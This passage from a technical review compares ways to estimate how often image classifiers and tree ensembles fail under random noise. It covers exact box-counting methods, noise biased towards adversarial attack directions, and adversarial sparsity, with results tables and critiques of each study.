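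The number of boxes grows very quickly. Schweimer and Scher reduced MNIST digits to 5 by 5 pixels and trained a forest of five trees with at most three levels each. Even for this tiny classifier, the calculation used between 5,736 and 48,128 boxes per picture and took two and a half to fifteen minutes. Ignoring boxes outside a region that contains at least 99% of the noise cut the time to between 1 and 99 seconds. This shortcut can overstate the failure probability by up to one percentage point. The differences were negligible in their tests, but an error bound of one percentage point is too loose for a system that may fail only once in a million cases.

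For larger forests, the grid soon has too many boxes to store. With just one threshold for each of 100 pixels, it would have about 10³⁰. For a single tree, the grid is finer than necessary because each end point is already a box. The grid for the iris tree had 32 boxes, but a four-level tree has at most 16 end points.

On pictures of up to 10 by 10 pixels, the exact results for single trees differed from those of a million random draws only from the third decimal place, so sampling still worked well with 100 inputs. The exact calculation is more useful when failures are too rare to sample. It doesn't extend to neural networks, whose boundaries have no such simple description. Schweimer and Scher did not compare their results with an attack.

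### Noise biased towards the attack

For image networks, Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tests how closely noise has to resemble an attack before it causes the same errors. Let *v* be the direction of the perturbation that an attack found, scaled to length 1, and let *z* be Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the picture's *D* colour values. The test perturbation is

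$$\delta_\kappa=\varepsilon\,\frac{\kappa v+z}{\lVert \kappa v+z\rVert_p}$$

where ε is the size limit of the attack. With κ = 0 the direction is random, and as κ grows, the perturbation turns towards the attack's. For each value of κ, Rossolini draws 256 perturbations per picture and records the share that cause an error.

The noise *z* has a length of about √*D*, which is 388 for an ordinary ImageNet picture, and the attack contributes a length of κ. When κ is much smaller than √*D*, noise makes up nearly all of the perturbation. When κ is as large as √*D* or larger, the attack's direction dominates. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the attack is about

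$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{D+\kappa^2}}$$

Rossolini uses κ* = *D*<sup>1/4</sup> as the reference point, about 20 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. The cosine is then about *D*<sup>−1/4</sup>, or 0.05 for ImageNet. It approaches zero as images get larger, but the bias is still measurable.

Part of the case for κ* comes from an experiment in which Rossolini ranked pictures by how often biased noise caused errors and compared this with their ranking under unbiased noise. The two rankings were similar at low κ and still fairly similar at κ*, but by then they had begun to diverge rapidly as κ rose.

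The main experiment used 2,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. FGSM takes one step along the gradient at the original picture, and MI-FGSM takes ten steps with momentum. PGN also adds noise at each step and favours regions where the loss is flat. Rossolini's own attack, DN, searches for a direction that still works when noise is added to it.

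| Attack | Pictures on which it succeeded | Errors under noise at κ* | κ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100.0% | 1.5% | 244 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 |
| PGN | 100.0% | 6.1% | 67 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 7.9% | 54 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| DN | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |

The 20-step PGD attack found an error in every picture, while FGSM failed to find one in 7.1% of them. But noise biased towards PGD's direction caused errors only 1.5% of the time, and noise biased towards FGSM's direction caused six times as many. A random direction is almost exactly 90 degrees from an attack's direction. To reach an error rate of 25%, the noise has to point within about 58 degrees of PGD's direction, compared with 82 degrees for FGSM and 84 for DN.

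Rossolini concludes that PGD mainly finds very narrow regions of error, like the box near point B, and that a weaker attack can be more informative about noise. The results support the advice not to judge the risk from noise by an attack's success rate. Even FGSM's success rate is too high to use for this, at about ten times the error rate at κ*.

The narrow-region explanation is less certain. FGSM uses the gradient at the original picture, so its direction should be very effective for tiny steps, while PGD optimizes its direction for the full size of the attack. In the ℓ2 version of the test, noise at κ* moves the picture only about 5% as far in the attack's direction as the attack does. FGSM's direction could therefore work better at κ* even if the errors PGD finds fill a large region further out.

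In the ℓ∞ version, the noise is also much shorter than the attack. The formula divides by the largest of about 150,000 Gaussian draws, usually about 4.6, so a typical colour value changes by less than a quarter of the limit, while PGD can change every value by the full limit. In the ℓ2 tests, noise and attack have the same length, and the gap between attacks shrinks. With a length of 1, PGD, FGSM and DN succeeded on 99.9%, 80.1% and 95.7% of pictures, and their error rates at κ* were 5.3%, 11.7% and 12.8%.

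The claim that noise at κ* is plausible as random noise is also weak. Random noise varies along the attack's direction with a standard deviation of 1, and κ* shifts it by almost 20. Unbiased noise would point that far towards the attack only about once in 10⁸⁶ draws, even though the reference noise is 87 degrees from the attack, close to the 90 degrees typical of random noise. The error rates at κ* are therefore not failure probabilities under uniform noise, and they probably overstate them. Rossolini says that the exact value isn't essential and that other values far below √*D* show similar trends.

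The paper is a preprint. Its noise has a fixed size and is independent across colour values apart from the bias. Such noise doesn't represent a cloud or a smudge on the lens, which might resemble an attack more or less than random noise does.

### Ranking networks by a weaker attack

The same experiments are also relevant to how an engineer should choose between networks. This table again uses the 4/255 limit. WideResNet-101 is related to ResNet-50 but larger, VGG-16 is an older design, and ViT-B is a vision transformer.

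| Network | PGD, 20 steps | FGSM | DN | Errors at κ*, biased towards DN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 99.5% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 92.9% | 99.0% | 10.6% |
| WideResNet-101 | 99.9% | 87.1% | 97.3% | 7.2% |
| ViT-B | 99.7% | 64.5% | 78.2% | 4.5% |

The 20-step attack succeeds almost everywhere, so it can't separate the networks. FGSM and DN rank them in the same order as the noise does, and the order is the same at 8/255 and at both ℓ2 limits in the paper. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, and the order may simply reflect how good the networks are in general. A tester could probably also separate them by giving the 20-step attack a smaller perturbation limit.

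A stronger attack can thus be a poorer guide to noise. This is compatible with the argument by Carlini and colleagues that a powerful attack's failure is strong evidence against failures from randomness, because Rossolini's results are about attacks that succeed. When an attack finds no error in a picture, the result is better evidence if the attack is stronger. For ResNet-50, FGSM found no error in 7.1% of the pictures, but PGD, a stronger attack, found errors in those pictures too.

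Strong attacks almost never fail on networks with ordinary training, so testing with them almost never gives a reassuring result. They fail more often on adversarially trained networks, which Rossolini did not test.

The classifier's own *confidence*, the probability it gives to its answer, might help find the pictures most at risk. At κ = 5, the network had low confidence in its answers for most of the pictures on which noise often caused errors. At κ = 50, noise also caused errors on many high-confidence pictures. Confidence is known to be unreliable under attack, but Rossolini suggests that it could still be useful for random noise. A road-sign camera could treat a low-confidence answer as a warning, though someone would have to check that this also works in rain and fog.

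### How many perturbations cause an error

A defence that removed 99% of the harmful perturbations around every picture would still have 0% accuracy under a perfect attack. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, use this example to argue for measuring how common harmful perturbations are. To compute their measure, *adversarial sparsity*, they restrict an attack to a small part of the perturbation set and enlarge that part until the attack succeeds. Harmful perturbations are rarer if the part has to be larger.

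For ℓ2 perturbations, they pick a random direction and find the smallest angle by which the attack must turn away from it to cause an error. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they start from random noise that moves every colour value up or down by the full limit. They then let the attack change more and more of these values, chosen at random, until it causes an error. They average the result over 100 random starts per picture.

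The experiments tested networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. For a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, the attack needed to control only 57 of the 3,072 colour values on average, while the rest stayed random. With standard adversarial training, it needed to control 277. The ℓ2 angles were 10 degrees with ordinary training and 32 degrees with adversarial training. Harmful perturbations are therefore easy to reach from almost anywhere in the ordinary network's perturbation set if an attacker deliberately controls the change.

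Among adversarially trained networks, sparsity did not rise with accuracy under attack. The network with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy under attack, 65.8%, had a sparsity of 202, while the ResNet-18 with 47.2% had 277. But Olivier and Raj measure sparsity only on pictures where an attack succeeds, so each network's figure covers different pictures. They point out that better training may first protect the pictures that had few harmful perturbations. The remaining pictures would have more, lowering the average sparsity even if the network had improved on every picture.

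Sparsity can distinguish networks that score about the same under attack. At large attack limits, an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one both scored close to zero, but the adversarially trained one had more than five times the sparsity. Among networks without adversarial training, which all scored 0% under attack, RICAP, a training method that pastes together parts of several pictures, raised the ℓ∞ sparsity from 57 to 105.

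Olivier and Raj also measured older defences that stronger attacks had broken. JPEG compression raised the ℓ∞ sparsity from 57 to 81, and smoothing the image raised it to 78, but neither increased the ℓ2 angle. They concluded that some broken defences do remove part of the harmful perturbations. This does not necessarily help against random noise, since Ford and colleagues had found that JPEG compression did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise on ImageNet.

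Sparsity still depends on a search, so it isn't a failure probability. If the boundary is flat, the ℓ2 angle is just another measure of the distance to the nearest error. A random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, so an attack of length ε has to turn by an angle whose sine is the distance divided by ε to reach it. For the ordinary ResNet-18, an angle of 10 degrees and a length of 0.5 give a distance of about 0.09.

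The ℓ∞ measure can also give the same score to classifiers with completely different failure rates. Suppose that *k* of the 2ⁿ ways to move *n* colour values up or down cause errors, and that these are scattered at random. An attack that controls *m* values can choose among 2ᵐ combinations, so it can expect to find an error once 2ᵐ is about 2ⁿ/*k*. The sparsity is therefore about

$$n-\log_2 k$$

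Olivier and Raj prove bounds around this value, which imply that at a sparsity of 57, random noise of this kind causes an error at most about twice in 10¹⁷ draws.

The attack also needs control of about 57 values on average against a linear classifier that adds up all 3,072 values with equal weights and has a score 51.5ε above its threshold. But this classifier's errors all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and random noise typically shifts its score up or down by 55ε, so the noise causes an error about 18% of the time. Fifty random draws would almost certainly be enough to distinguish the two classifiers.
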